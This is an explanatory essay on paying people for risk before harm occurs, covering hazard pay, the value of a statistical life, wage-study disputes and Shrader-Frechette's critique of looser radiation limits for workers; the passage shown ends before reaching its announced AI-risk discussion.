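# Paying People for Risk Before Harm Occurs: Hazard Pay, Its Critics, and AI Risk

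## What it means to pay people for a risk before any harm occurs

Ex ante compensation is money or another benefit that people receive for exposure to a risk, before anyone knows whether harm will follow. The standard example is hazard pay, which compensates workers for the danger of a job, whether the contract states it or it is built into the wage. Economists have used such pay to defend a double standard that lets workers face more of a hazard than the public. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that the pay does not justify the risk. A similar dispute arises over artificial intelligence, whose developers promise the public large benefits while exposing it to some danger.

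If 10,000 factory workers each accept a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, and each earns $1,000 a year more than similar workers in safer plants, their employers pay an extra $10 million a year and, on average, one more worker dies each year. The economists Thomas Kniesner and W. Kip Viscusi use an example like this, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, to introduce the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total that a group accepts for small risks that add up to one expected death. Nobody can know in advance who this "statistical" victim will be, or whether there will be one. If the risks are independent, the extra danger kills nobody in about 37 years out of 100, but the employers still owe the $10 million in those years because they are paying for exposure to the risk.

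### Payment before and after, made and merely possible

In a year with one death, each of the 10,000 workers receives $1,000, including the one who dies. Ex post compensation goes only to those who suffer the harm, or to their families, after it has happened. If an employer spent the same $10 million this way, the bereaved family would receive all of it and everyone else nothing. The employer's average cost would be the same, but the workers would have insurance rather than something closer to a lottery.

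The choice between the two matters most when a victim later asks for more money. Someone who thinks the wage premium was full compensation will answer that the worker was already paid and chose to take the risk. *Ex Ante/Ex Post*, a paper about changes in the law, treats this as part of a general problem of when the government should rescue people from the bad results of their own risky choices. The answer depends partly on whether they really made the choice and partly on whether the earlier payment was adequate.

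In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed that a change makes society better off if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do compensate them. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the English Corn Laws, which harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. As Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor thought economists only had to show that the winners could cover the landowners' losses, and that whether to pay the landowners was a political matter. A Pareto improvement is a stricter standard because it requires that some people actually end up better off and nobody ends up worse off.

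The two standards differ widely for risk. Suppose a factory's chimney puts the same 1-in-10,000 yearly risk on 10,000 neighbours, each of whom would have accepted $1,000 for it. If the owners and customers gain $15 million, the chimney passes the Kaldor-Hicks test by $5 million, whether or not any neighbour is paid.

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can also contradict itself. In his example, a change of policy raises the total quantity of one good and lowers that of another. The person who gains from the change could compensate the loser, but so could the person who would gain from reversing it, so each policy counts as better than the other. Glick and Lozada, economists at the University of Utah, add that efficiency tests of this kind favour the wealthy, because they depend on who already owns what. Poorer people will usually accept less money for a given risk, for example,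 so a chimney would pass the test more easily in a poor neighbourhood, where the hypothetical compensation is smaller.

### Three jobs that a payment can do

Even when the money does change hands, it may be doing quite different work.

Payment for a risk may serve to persuade someone to consent to it. Suppose an employer offers $1,000 and the worker, who could turn it down, accepts. If anything makes the exposure acceptable here, it is the worker's agreement, and the money is only the reason for agreeing. Someone who would have done the job for $200 has consented just as much as someone who held out for the full $1,000. Assessing the consent requires checking whether the worker understood the danger, what other jobs were on offer, and whether the worker was in urgent need.

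Payment may replace consent. Suppose a company vents a chemical over a town without asking and sends each resident a cheque. Nobody agreed to the risk, so if the venting is permissible, the payment must make it so. The cheque must presumably provide at least full compensation, which leaves each resident no worse off, in their own judgment, than if the company had not imposed the risk. Two traditions disagree about whether even that is enough. In a 1988 passage quoted at the head of the chapter *Consent* (2015), the legal philosopher Jules Coleman wrote that on the classical liberal view, an injurer never respects people's rights merely by compensating them for what he took without asking, while on the economic view, compensation can sometimes give victims everything they are entitled to.

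The payment may instead even out burdens among people who already accept the activity. Suppose the residents of a region have all agreed that they want an airport. The households under the flight path will bear more than their share of the noise and crash risk, and a payment from everyone else makes up for this. The payment isn't needed to authorise the airport, because the residents have already agreed to it. If the payment never comes, the households can complain that the burdens are unfairly shared, which is different from complaining that nobody had the right to build.

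A single payment can serve more than one of these purposes, which makes them easy to confuse. A sum can be large enough to leave people no worse off even if they never agreed to take it, and someone can freely sign a contract that gives them an unfair share of the danger. The economic theory of hazard pay is a theory of persuasion, because it describes what employers must offer before workers will accept a risk.

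### Smith's theory of equalizing wages

That theory goes back to Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith argued in Book I, Chapter X that where people can freely choose and change their work, the advantages and disadvantages of different jobs in a neighbourhood must, taken as a whole, be equal or tend toward equality. People would crowd into a job that was plainly better than the rest, lowering its pay, and leave one that was plainly worse until its pay rose. Wages therefore differ to make up for disadvantages such as dirt, disgrace and irregular work.

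In Smith's best-known comparison, a blacksmith, though a skilled craftsman, seldom earned as much in twelve hours as a collier, a mere labourer, did in eight. The collier therefore usually earned at least 50% more per hour. The blacksmith's work was less dangerous, but it was also a little cleaner and done in daylight above ground, so the comparison cannot isolate how much of the difference was pay for danger. Smith later reports that colliers earned about double the common wage at Newcastle and about triple in many parts of Scotland. He attributes the whole difference to hardship, disagreeableness and dirt, and does not mention danger in that explanation.

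Adam Smith thought that people undervalue the chance of loss, and that the young do so most, at the age when they choose a trade. As evidence, he noted that at least nineteen houses in twenty were not insured against fire, although premiums were moderate. Common soldiers earned less than labourers, and sailors earned about the same as labourers in the port, despite the skill and danger their work involved. Smith concluded that hazards do not raise wages when people hope to escape them by courage and skill. Where courage is useless, as in trades known to be unwholesome, he found wages "always remarkably high". If he was right, we would expect workers to earn extra for work in a workshop that slowly poisons them, but little or nothing extra for the risk of falling from a mast.

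Smith added that even under perfect freedom, the equality holds only for jobs that are well known and long established, are in their ordinary state, and are the main occupation of the people who do them. He excluded new trades because their employers must pay extra to lure workers away from their old jobs. But new trades can also pay too little for risk, since workers cannot hold out for more pay for a danger that nobody has yet discovered. Smith also did not believe that perfect freedom existed, and wrote that the policy of Europe nowhere allowed it.

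### How a market sets the premium

The modern version keeps Smith's mechanism and adds differences among firms and among workers. Kniesner and Leeth (2010), in *Hedonic Wage Equilibrium*, start with the employer. Safety equipment costs money, but it can raise output, and it reduces insurance premiums, fines for breaking safety rules and the wages needed to attract staff. A firm adds equipment until the last addition costs as much as it earns or saves the firm. How much safety that produces varies among firms. An office can become very safe at little cost, while a logging company would have to spend so much that it finds it cheaper to leave some danger in place and pay workers higher wages to accept it.

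Workers also differ in the rate at which they would trade safety for money, and those who mind danger least end up in the dangerous jobs. The resulting pattern of wages and risks is called the hedonic wage function, "hedonic" because it reflects how pleasant one job is compared with another. The compensating wage differential is the increase in pay along this function from a safer job to a riskier one that is otherwise similar.

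Viscusi (1993), in *The Value of Risks to Life and Health*, gives the worker's side in a line of algebra. Let U(w) be the worker's utility from wage w when healthy, V(w) the utility when injured, and p the chance of injury. Expected utility is (1 − p)U(w) + pV(w). To keep that constant as the risk rises, the wage must rise at the rate

dw/dp = [U(w) − V(w)] / [(1 − p)U′(w) + pV′(w)]

The top of the fraction is what the worker stands to lose from an injury, and the bottom is the expected value to the worker of one more dollar. The result is positive as long as the worker prefers health to injury and more money to less, even if the worker is not risk-averse. Better benefits after an injury raise V(w), which shrinks the top of the fraction, so a worker with good insurance will accept a smaller premium beforehand. Richer workers tend to want more for the same risk because an extra dollar is worth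 less to them.

An employer that needs a hundred workers usually cannot set a separate risk premium for each. Suppose it ranks applicants by the smallest premium each would accept, starting with the lowest, and the hundredth wants $1,000. It must then pay everyone it hires $1,000, so the hundredth worker, called the marginal worker, sets the premium. A worker who would have accepted $300 gets $700 more than they required, which economists call rent, and someone who wants $5,000 works elsewhere.

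Kniesner and Viscusi (2022) point out in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* that only the workers at the margin need to understand the risk for everyone to be paid for it. The employer would be short-handed without them, so it has to offer a wage they will accept. An uninformed colleague on the same shift receives the same $1,000 without having consented to the risk, since nobody can agree to a danger they have never heard of. If enough applicants are uninformed, the employer can fill the roster with them, and the premium shrinks.

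The theory assumes that workers know the risks, that they can change jobs, and that employers compete to hire them. Each assumption is open to doubt. A single worker sees very little of what an employer can learn from the experience of many workers over many years. Workers must also be able to quit. Peter Dorman and Les Boden, writing for the Economic Policy Institute, object that the model assumes full employment, with no worker wanting to switch to another job they are qualified to do, whereas real labour markets usually have people queuing for work. Competition fails under monopsony, where one employer or very few do the hiring. However, Cramer, Kniesner and Viscusi (2025), in *Employer Monopsony Power Does Not Reduce the Value of a Statistical Life*, find that American workers in more concentrated labour markets earn lower wages but receive more pay for each additional unit of risk.

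A lack of information or alternatives can keep the premium down, and it also weakens the consent that the premium is supposed to secure. A worker with no other offer is in a poor position to bargain or refuse.

### From wages to the value of a statistical life

To measure the premium, economists collect data on many workers and fit an equation of this form:

ln(wage) = a + bX + θp

Here ln(wage) is the natural logarithm of the hourly wage and a is a constant. X stands for everything else about the worker and the job that might affect pay, such as education, experience, union coverage and region, and b stands for their effects. The risk p is the number of deaths per year per 100,000 workers in that line of work. The number of interest is θ, which is roughly the proportion by which the wage rises when p goes up by one.

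X includes controls because a plain comparison would mislead. Well-paid people buy more safety, as they buy more of most good things, and John Stuart Mill observed that the best jobs also tend to be the best paid. An economist who compared executives with farmhands without controls might conclude that danger lowers wages. Whether the controls solve this problem is disputed.

The value of a statistical life then follows by multiplication:

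VSL = θ × mean wage × 2,000 hours × 100,000

Suppose that the mean wage is $30 an hour and θ is 0.0015. One more death per 100,000 workers is then associated with 0.15 per cent more pay, which is 4.5 cents an hour, or $90 over a working year of 2,000 hours. If 100,000 workers each get $90 for a risk that will on average kill one of them, they receive $9 million in total, which is the VSL. The workers in the opening example got $1,000 for a risk ten times as large, or $100 for each death per 100,000, so their VSL was $10 million.

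Real estimates are of similar size. Cramer and colleagues used about 1.3 million observations of American workers between 2011 and 2021, with a mean wage of $29.35, to estimate θ at about 0.0023 and the VSL at $13.4 million in 2022 dollars. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about $9 million to $18 million, so even with a sample this large, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

Any one worker receives far less than figures in the millions might suggest. According to Kniesner and Viscusi, the death rate in 2019 was about 23 per 100,000 in American agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting, and 0.3 in finance and insurance. At $90 for each death per 100,000, a worker who moved from the lower risk to the higher one in an otherwise identical job would gain a little over $2,000 a year, on a salary of about $60,000.

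### Why the figure is not the price of a life

In these examples, each of 100,000 people accepted $90 for an added 1-in-100,000 risk of death. The $9 million is the total of those payments, and nobody sold a life for that amount. The VSL is a rate, like miles per hour: a car can travel at sixty miles per hour for one minute without covering sixty miles. A person who accepts $90 for a 1-in-100,000 risk has not shown what they would want for a 1-in-10 risk, let alone for certain death, and there may be no such sum.

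Viscusi's account shows why the rate doesn't hold for large increases in risk. The wage equation fits a line through the choices of different people, each at the level of risk that suits them. A cautious clerk moved to a logger's level of risk would still be cautious, and so would want more pay than the line indicates. The larger the increase in risk, the larger the shortfall is likely to be.

Popular explanations often skip this step. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) quotes a hypothetical example from the New York Times in which lumberjacks must get an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them. The example's conclusion, that most Americans would give up $1,000 to avoid the same risk, does not follow, because lumberjacks are people who were willing to take the job and most Americans might want a good deal more.

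American government agencies nonetheless apply the rate to people other than the workers whose wages produced it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they have used VSL estimates for three decades to value in money the deaths that health, safety and environmental rules prevent. At $9 million per death, a rule that would prevent five expected deaths a year has an annual benefit of $45 million. If compliance would cost industry $60 million a year, the rule fails on those numbers, and the people it would have protected go on bearing the risk without receiving the $90. The workers behind the estimate were paid for jobs they had taken, but the agency uses their rate in a Kaldor-Hicks calculation, which requires only that compensation be possible.

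## Whether dangerous jobs pay more

Dangerous jobs often pay less than safe ones. *Risk without reward*, a paper by Peter Dorman and Les Boden for the Economic Policy Institute, gives the example of American nursing assistants. There are about 1.5 million of them, their injury rate is more than twice the workforce average, and their median pay is barely above the poverty level for a family of four. This is compatible with the theory of hazard pay, which compares only jobs that are otherwise similar. So economists have to estimate the premium for risk, and they disagree about whether the premium they find is real.

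### What the wage studies found

Most estimates come from fitting the wage equation to a single cross-section, one survey of many workers in which each is assigned the official death rate for their line of work. In 2003 Viscusi and Joseph Aldy reviewed more than 60 such studies from about thirty years and many countries. Most of the studies found higher pay where the risk was higher. Hintermann, Alberini and Markandya report in *Estimating the Value of Safety with Labor Market Data* that Viscusi and Aldy recommended a VSL of $5 million to $9 million for the United States, in 2000 dollars. That is $50 to $90 a year in extra pay per worker for each additional death per 100,000 workers. British estimates usually fall between $4 million and $11 million, though a few are far higher, up to $68.5 million.

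These studies shaped policy. In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency based its VSL of $6.1 million on 26 studies, 21 of them wage studies. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a money value on lives saved when setting limits on fine particulate matter and ozone, according to the New York Times article that prompted *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*.

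A premium of this size is hard to detect. The British men whom Hintermann and colleagues studied faced an average risk of 1.24 deaths per 100,000 a year. At a VSL of $7 million, the middle of Viscusi and Aldy's range, that risk should earn a man about £50 extra a year, or 0.25% of the average income of £20,628. Schooling, experience, region and employer all affect wages much more, so a small error in controlling for any of them can hide a real premium or produce a false one.

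### What the official risk figures miss

Nobody records the danger each worker faces, so researchers use group averages. In a 2013 study, Viscusi sorted over 126,000 workers into 50 industries and 10 occupations, so about 250 people on average shared each risk figure. Within each group, this method treats workers at careful and careless employers as equally exposed. EPI objects that if careful employers also pay better, the riskier jobs within a group actually pay less, and the average hides this.

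*On the Measurement of Job Risk in Hedonic Wage Models* (Black and Kniesner, 2003) compares four official measures of the risk of dying at work, from two American agencies, some by industry and some by occupation. Perfect measures would have a correlation of 1, but the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.30 to 0.53, and from 0.02 to 0.41 with a full set of controls. The measures match poorly partly because they average over jobs with different risks. An industry average gives a coal company's secretary the same risk as its miners, and a broad occupational average groups police officers with dental assistants because both are service workers.

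Black and Kniesner found that the errors in measures of job risk are not random. For instance, a convenience store may put its older and male clerks on the night shift, when robberies are most likely, while the official risk figure is the same for every clerk. The error then depends on age and sex, which also affect wages, so it can bias the estimated premium in either direction. Random error would normally push the estimate towards zero, which could mean that the true premium is larger than the published ones. Many of the VSLs Black and Kniesner calculated were negative. In one case, using a second risk measure to correct for errors in the first made the estimated premium for men more than 40 times larger.

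The figures also leave out disease. A little over 5,000 Americans died of injuries at work in 2018, but EPI cites an estimate of 26,000 to 72,000 deaths a year from occupational diseases, and nobody knows how these divide among industries and occupations. Suppose disease kills ten times as many workers as injury does. If those deaths occur in the same jobs as the injuries, a worker who appears to get $90 for one extra death per 100,000 is really getting it for about eleven extra deaths, and the VSL falls to roughly a tenth of its published value. If they occur mostly in jobs with few accidents, the jobs that look safest are the most dangerous, and the apparent premium for danger is closer to a penalty. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the wage studies don't have the data to show where.

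Accident statistics leave out illness caused by work. This is a problem for both supporters and critics of the theory that dangerous jobs pay more, because Adam Smith expected the clearest premium in trades known to be unwholesome. A reader of *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* gave an example from the journal of William Brewer, who visited the mercury mines at New Idria, California, in the 1860s. Men who cleaned the condensers there for three or four days often permanently ruined their health. The job paid twenty dollars a day, and Brewer reported no shortage of men willing to do it. Accident statistics would miss both the danger and the pay for it. About 40 per cent of the deaths they do count are from motor vehicle accidents, which few people have in mind when they talk about hazardous work.

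### Good employers and able workers

Some industries pay all their workers more because they face little competition for customers, use a lot of machinery per worker, or have strong unions. If those industries are also dangerous, a wage equation that omits these features will make a premium for working in oil or steel look like a premium for danger. J. Paul Leigh found in 1995 that the effect of risk on pay was no longer statistically significant once he accounted for differences in general wage levels between industries. Hintermann and colleagues note that risk varies so closely with industry that it may be impossible to separate their effects in the data, in which case Leigh's method would have removed a real premium for danger along with the false one.

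Dorman and Paul Hagstrom avoided part of this difficulty in 1998 by adding variables that research had already found to matter for pay gaps between industries. According to EPI, the premium in their 1980s data then disappeared for everyone except union members, and even the union premium was smaller than the average that Viscusi and co-authors had found in the same data. Dorman and Boden complain that no specialist in VSL estimates has used such variables in the two decades since. They conclude that the premium in the literature comes largely from faulty methods, though they accept that some workers do earn extra for danger.

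They also offer circumstantial evidence. If the theory were right, employers would have to pay more for other drawbacks too, such as insecure jobs, rigid hours, long commutes and a lack of sick leave. Economists have looked for these premiums for decades with little success. A 2018 study of nine job attributes by Nicole Maestas and colleagues found that better-paid workers also had better conditions, so inequality was greater when conditions were counted as part of pay. It would be odd if wages compensated workers for the risk of death but for almost no other unpleasant feature of work.

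Those who believe dangerous jobs pay more reply that people who can earn high pay give up some of it for safer, more pleasant jobs. Controls for schooling and experience miss some of this earning ability, so the estimated premiums for danger, commuting and insecurity come out too small or even negative.

DeLeire and Timmins (2008), in *Roy Model Sorting and Non-Random Selection*, show how large the distortion could be, even among workers who are equally able on average but suited to different jobs. They simulate a million workers, who each choose the job that suits them best. One job is safe, and the other is risky and pays exactly $1 more to a worker of average talent for both. If individual talent affects pay more in the safe job, the people with the most to gain from that job choose it and raise its average wage. The observed gap then shrinks to 54 cents, or to 27 cents if workers who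 are good at one job also tend to be good at the other, even though the true premium is still $1.

DeLeire and Timmins then corrected for this kind of sorting in American data from 1983 to 2002 and obtained VSLs three to four times larger than the usual method gave. The corrections need strong assumptions. One relies on the lowest wage in each occupation, which a single wrong survey answer can distort, and the other assumes that talent in one job is unrelated to talent in another. Sorting can also exaggerate the premium if talent matters more in the risky job. They mention a further upward bias that their method cannot remove, because some workers are better than others at avoiding accidents. Unmeasured skill is therefore a reason to distrust a finding of no premium, but these corrections do not give a reliable estimate of the real one.

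### Following the same worker

Researchers can account for unmeasured talent by following the same people over time. Someone who moves from a warehouse to a building site takes their ability with them, so the change in pay should reflect the change of job. Hintermann and colleagues did this for 2,458 men in England and Wales between 2001 and 2003. They first treated the data as a cross-section and found a large premium, with a VSL between £11 million and £28 million depending on the controls. When they compared each man only with himself, the premium disappeared. More elaborate methods that allowed for wages and risk affecting each other gave estimates that were negative or indistinguishable from zero.

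The paper concludes that if a premium exists, it cannot be detected in the data. Comparing each man with himself, with controls for industry and occupation, gives an estimated effect of 0.03 per cent of pay for one more death per 100,000. The margin of error runs from about −0.4 per cent to +0.45 per cent. That range excludes the 0.55 per cent premium found in the cross-section with the same controls, but it easily includes the 0.23 per cent behind the recent American VSL of $13.4 million. Britain's workplace death rate had also fallen from about 5.8 per 100,000 in 1959 to 0.7 in 2004, so men who changed jobs seldom changed their risk by much. Some of the changes in the data may be clerical corrections to the industry code.

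American panel data have the same weakness. The monopsony study that produced the $13.4 million figure also followed a smaller group of workers over time and estimated their VSL at $20 million, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −$1.7 million to $41.8 million. That interval is too wide to show whether these workers earned a large premium for risk or none.

### Changes in danger that workers did not choose

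More recent studies use cases where danger changes for reasons unrelated to the worker's talent or the employer's generosity. Kurt Lavetti studied the pay of fishing crews in Alaska, where the sea is much more dangerous at some times than at others. Jonathan Lee and Laura Taylor used randomized safety inspections of workplaces. Because inspectors visit plants at random, inspected and uninspected plants should otherwise be similar. If inspections make the work safer and wages then grow more slowly than at other plants, the difference is unlikely to come from unusual workers or generous firms. Both studies found that riskier work pays more.

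Dorman replied to both in January 2026, in the comments on *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*. He objects that the Alaskan study does not properly separate the danger of fishing in foul weather from the misery of it. A crew's higher pay for a winter trip may compensate for the cold rather than the danger. Even so, Dorman would not be surprised by a real danger premium there, because the risks are vivid and well known and he thinks capable deckhands are in short supply.

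He had not looked closely at the inspection study, but he doubted that it measured how wage responses varied between plants. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so if inspections lower wages by reducing what new hires are paid, the effect should be strongest where turnover is high. He also wanted case studies of a few plants where wages came under downward pressure after an inspection had improved safety. More generally, he objects to claiming that a mechanism exists when the data are merely consistent with it.

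These objections are weaker than the ones Dorman and Boden bring against the older literature. The one about foul weather concerns how much of the extra pay is for the risk of death, and the one about turnover concerns where the premium appears and how it arises. Neither supports the claim that the premium merely reflects better employers or more capable workers, which randomization was meant to address. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the finding applies to other jobs. A premium on Alaskan boats, where everyone knows the danger and skilled workers can go elsewhere, is poor evidence that janitors are paid extra for breathing solvents.

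### Who receives less

A single average also hides large differences between workers. In a 2003 study, Viscusi found that added risk raised Black workers' pay by a smaller percentage than white workers' pay. For one more death per 100,000 workers, the percentage increase for Black workers was a little under 60 per cent of that for white workers. For non-fatal injuries, it was just under two-thirds. The gap in money is wider still, because the smaller percentage applies to a lower wage. EPI argues that if nobody believes Black workers care less about dying, their premium cannot measure what their lives are worth to them, and it is hard to see why the larger premium should do so for white workers. Economists who defend the method usually answer that the two groups may want the same things but face different job offers. In saying so, they concede that the premium depends on what employers offer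 as well as on what workers want.

For immigrants, the estimated premium can be negative. Viscusi and Nick Marquiss (2020) calculated how pay changes with one more death per 100,000 workers, and EPI reports their results for two years:

| Workers | 2007 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the United States | +0.29% | +0.29% |
| Immigrants from Mexico | −0.46% | −0.48% |
| Other immigrants | +0.13% | −0.16% |

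The middle row more likely means that the worst jobs open to Mexican immigrants are both dangerous and badly paid than that these workers give up pay in order to face more danger. This fits an earlier study by Joni Hersch and Viscusi, which found that Mexican immigrants who spoke no English did worse than those who did. Both studies measured risk only by industry, so the coal secretary problem applies fully to both.

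The premium also varies with union membership and income. Viscusi and Aldy found that in nine of the ten American studies that looked at unions, members received larger premiums than non-members, and in several the non-members' premium was negligible or negative. In a 2010 study, Kniesner, Viscusi and James Ziliak found that the percentage premium was almost 50 per cent higher for the top quarter of earners than for the bottom quarter. They thought that people want more safety as they get richer, while Dorman and Boden think that better-paid people have more power to demand compensation, and the wage data fit both explanations.

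Unemployment offers a better test of the role of power, since it weakens a worker's position without obviously changing how much they value their health. Bender and Mridha, in *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials*, compared 42,429 workers in 242 American metropolitan areas between 1996 and 2001. They measured danger by the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers that led to time off work. When they ignored unemployment, each additional case per 100 workers was associated with 0.26 per cent more pay. When they let this premium vary with local unemployment, it was 0.57 per cent at zero unemployment and fell by 0.07 percentage points for each additional percentage point of unemployment. On those figures, the premium would be 0.29 per cent at 4 per cent unemployment and almost zero at 8 per cent.

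The decline was steepest for men and for workers outside unions, whose premium would reach zero at just under 5 per cent unemployment. Union members kept theirs almost regardless of local conditions. Bender and Mridha looked only at non-fatal risks, and their straight-line estimate probably makes the premium's disappearance look neater than it is. But the pattern fits the idea that the premium depends on workers' ability to turn the job down. An employer filling a dangerous post has to offer more than nearby safe jobs pay, and in a slump workers have fewer safe jobs to take instead.

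### Markets with few employers

By the same reasoning, monopsony should shrink the premium, because workers with one or two possible employers cannot easily walk away either. The American monopsony study found the opposite. It measures concentration by each employer's share of the online job advertisements for an occupation in a local area. The VSL was $5.6 million in fairly competitive markets, at the 30th percentile of concentration, $12.9 million at the median, and $19 million at the 70th percentile. Part of the gap arises because concentrated markets contain different occupations, but a gap remained within broad occupations. When the study split each broad occupation's markets in half by concentration, the VSL was about $17 million in the more concentrated half and $11 million in the less concentrated half.

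Workers in highly concentrated markets still earned almost 2 per cent less than comparable workers elsewhere. If each extra unit of risk adds a lot to the wage, a low-paid worker who wants a safer job has to give up more pay to get it. According to the paper, such workers therefore end up in more dangerous jobs. In its data, a market with 10 per cent more concentration had a death rate between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent higher.

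The size of the effect is less certain than a sample of 1.3 million observations suggests. The study had the home county of only about 42 per cent of respondents and used state averages of concentration for the rest. It also used national death rates. If a given job is more dangerous in a one-employer town than in the country as a whole, workers there bear more risk than the figures show, and the study overstates how much they are paid for a given level of risk. Still, the finding counts against any simple rule that less bargaining power means a smaller premium. It fits a pattern in which employers set a low basic wage and then add a large premium for danger.

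### Whether the premium is enough

Suppose a worker would need an extra $1,000 a year to be as well off in a dangerous job as in a similar safe one. The dangerous job pays only $300 extra, but the worker takes it because no safe job is available. The wage equation will show a premium of $300, and an economist who assumes that the market is in balance will conclude that the worker valued the risk at $300. A positive estimate alone therefore cannot show that workers are fully compensated. Kevin Lang and Sumon Majumdar proved in 2004 that when workers have to spend time searching for jobs, they are fully compensated only in a special case. Jobs that are both worse paid and more dangerous can survive alongside better ones.

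Workers may also accept too little pay because they avoid thinking about the danger. EPI reports that people in risky jobs often say, "You have to get it out of your mind." Someone who manages this will ask for less than they would if they kept the risk in mind.

By a rough calculation, the premium could fall far short of what injured workers lose. According to EPI, an injury that keeps an American off work for a week or more reduces their earnings by around 20 per cent over at least the next ten years, or about $100,000 for someone on $50,000 a year. If one worker in 100 has such an injury each year, each would need a premium of $1,000 a year to cover the lost earnings alone. Even those who receive workers' compensation recover less than a fifth of lost wages, so the premium would still have to cover over $800, before counting any pain. The 0.26 per cent that Bender and Mridha measured for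 one more case per 100 workers comes to $130. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because their count includes injuries that keep people off work for only a day or two, but short absences would have to make up most of the count to account for the difference.

A more direct method is to ask workers how satisfied they are. If wages fully offset danger, people in dangerous jobs should be as satisfied as similar people in safe ones. *Are dangerous jobs paid better?* (Georgantzis and Vasileiou, 2013) applied this idea to a 2004 survey of 3,030 workers without university degrees in France, Greece, Britain and the Netherlands. About a third described their job as dangerous at least sometimes. On a ten-point scale, these workers rated their satisfaction with physical risk at 5.1 on average, compared with 7.3 for the others. They also earned less, €6.70 an hour after tax compared with €7.80.

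Since different people choose dangerous and safe jobs, the researchers estimated what each worker would earn in either kind and checked whether the difference was related to satisfaction. If pay exactly cancels out danger, there should be no relationship. In Britain and Greece there was a clear relationship. The more a dangerous job would add to a person's pay, the less satisfied that person was with the risk. Georgantzis and Vasileiou take this to mean that the market does not fully pay for danger.

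Satisfaction with risk is a demanding standard, however, because a diver can consider the money excellent and still dislike the chance of drowning. Full compensation depends on how people fare overall, and the two groups were much closer on overall job satisfaction, at 6.5 and 6.8. The relationship with pay also changed sign in France and Britain, where workers who stood to earn more from dangerous work were more satisfied with their jobs as a whole. There was no clear pattern in Greece. The paper suggests that security, convenient hours or interesting work can make up for danger that the wage does not cover. Neither measure fit the prediction of full compensation through wages in every country, but the overall scores suggest that the shortfall is smaller than satisfaction with risk alone would imply.

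## Shrader-Frechette's argument that hazard pay does not justify workplace risk

American rules let a nuclear worker receive fifty times as much radiation in a year as a member of the public. The limits are 5,000 millirem for the worker and 100 for the public, where a millirem measures a dose weighted by its harm to the body. Shrader-Frechette (2001), in *Workplace Pollution*, asks what could justify this double standard. She finds that policymakers mainly defend it by saying that workers accept the extra exposure and are paid for it in their wages. She thinks this defense fails even if dangerous jobs do pay more, which wage studies have not settled.

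### The double standard for radiation

Before 1990, by her account, the limits for workers and the public differed only by a factor of ten. She takes the larger gap since then as a sign that protection for workers has been getting worse. But the gap grew because the public limit fell from 500 to 100 while the workers' cap stayed at 5,000, so it does not show that workers lost protection. She also mentions a tighter limit for workers, an average of 2,000 a year over five years, but that figure comes from international recommendations of 1990. American regulations contain only the yearly cap.

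Differences in exposure time and sensitivity may justify part of the gap between workplace and public standards, even if wages do not. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so workplace air could contain four times as much of a chemical as the air the public breathes, and the worker would still take in no more of it at work than a neighbour does all year. This reasoning does not apply to radiation, because the worker and public limits are both annual totals. A better reason for a stricter public radiation limit is that the public includes children, who are more sensitive to radiation.

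The size of the gap is partly a political choice. Using figures mostly from the 1970s, Shrader-Frechette reports that German limits for chemicals in workplace air were often a tenth of American limits or lower.

A second American rule, known as ALARA, has pushed actual doses below the limits by requiring nuclear plants, hospitals and universities to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to drop ALARA and keep the limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that facilities would instead have to take stronger precautions as workers' doses neared the limit. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that it was removing ambiguity and leaving the standards for workers and the public unchanged. The Energy Department, which owns the plants in Shrader-Frechette's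 main case study, has already stopped using ALARA. If doses rise as a result, the difference between the two limits will matter more in practice.

Shrader-Frechette writes that no level of radiation is safe. This follows from the linear no-threshold model, under which fifty times the dose brings fifty times the added risk of cancer. Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that scientists have trouble testing the model below a few hundred millirem, because they cannot easily distinguish cancers caused by radiation from those with other causes. A worker at the yearly limit receives a dose well above that level.

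### The exploitation-avoidance argument

The economists whom Shrader-Frechette opposes do not believe that every wage bargain is fair. Viscusi and others accept that the market works badly when workers do not know what they are agreeing to, and they want employers or the government to educate them. She calls the resulting defence of hazard pay the exploitation-avoidance argument. It runs roughly as follows:

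1. Employers can exploit workers who do not know how dangerous their jobs are.
2. Workers who know the danger, and accept a wage that pays them for it, have chosen the risk voluntarily.
3. Society may allow greater risks when people choose them than when others impose them.
4. So a laxer standard for workplaces exploits nobody, provided that workers know the risks and receive the extra pay.

She agrees that imposed risks should meet a stricter standard than chosen ones. Her quarrel is with the idea that knowledge and pay are enough to make a choice voluntary, and with the assumption that workers have the knowledge. Her reply also has four steps:

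1. Employers often withhold information about danger.
2. Workers often fail to take in the information they get.
3. Even workers who understand the danger and earn a generous premium may have no other job to go to.
4. So knowledge and pay do not guarantee a voluntary choice, and they do not justify the double standard by themselves.

Better education could in principle fix the failures of information, but workers would still lack alternatives even if they understood every warning. The lack of alternatives is therefore the part of the reply that challenges the argument itself.

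She also attributes to Viscusi and the engineer Chauncey Starr the claim that the risk of an occupation rises with the cube of its wage. The death rate for Americans in farming, forestry and fishing is about 77 times that in finance and insurance, so under this rule they would earn more than four times as much as people in finance. The wage studies imply that they earn only a few per cent extra for the risk. Shrader-Frechette is right to reject the cube rule, but it oversimplifies the economists' case, which needs only this modest premium.

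### What workers know

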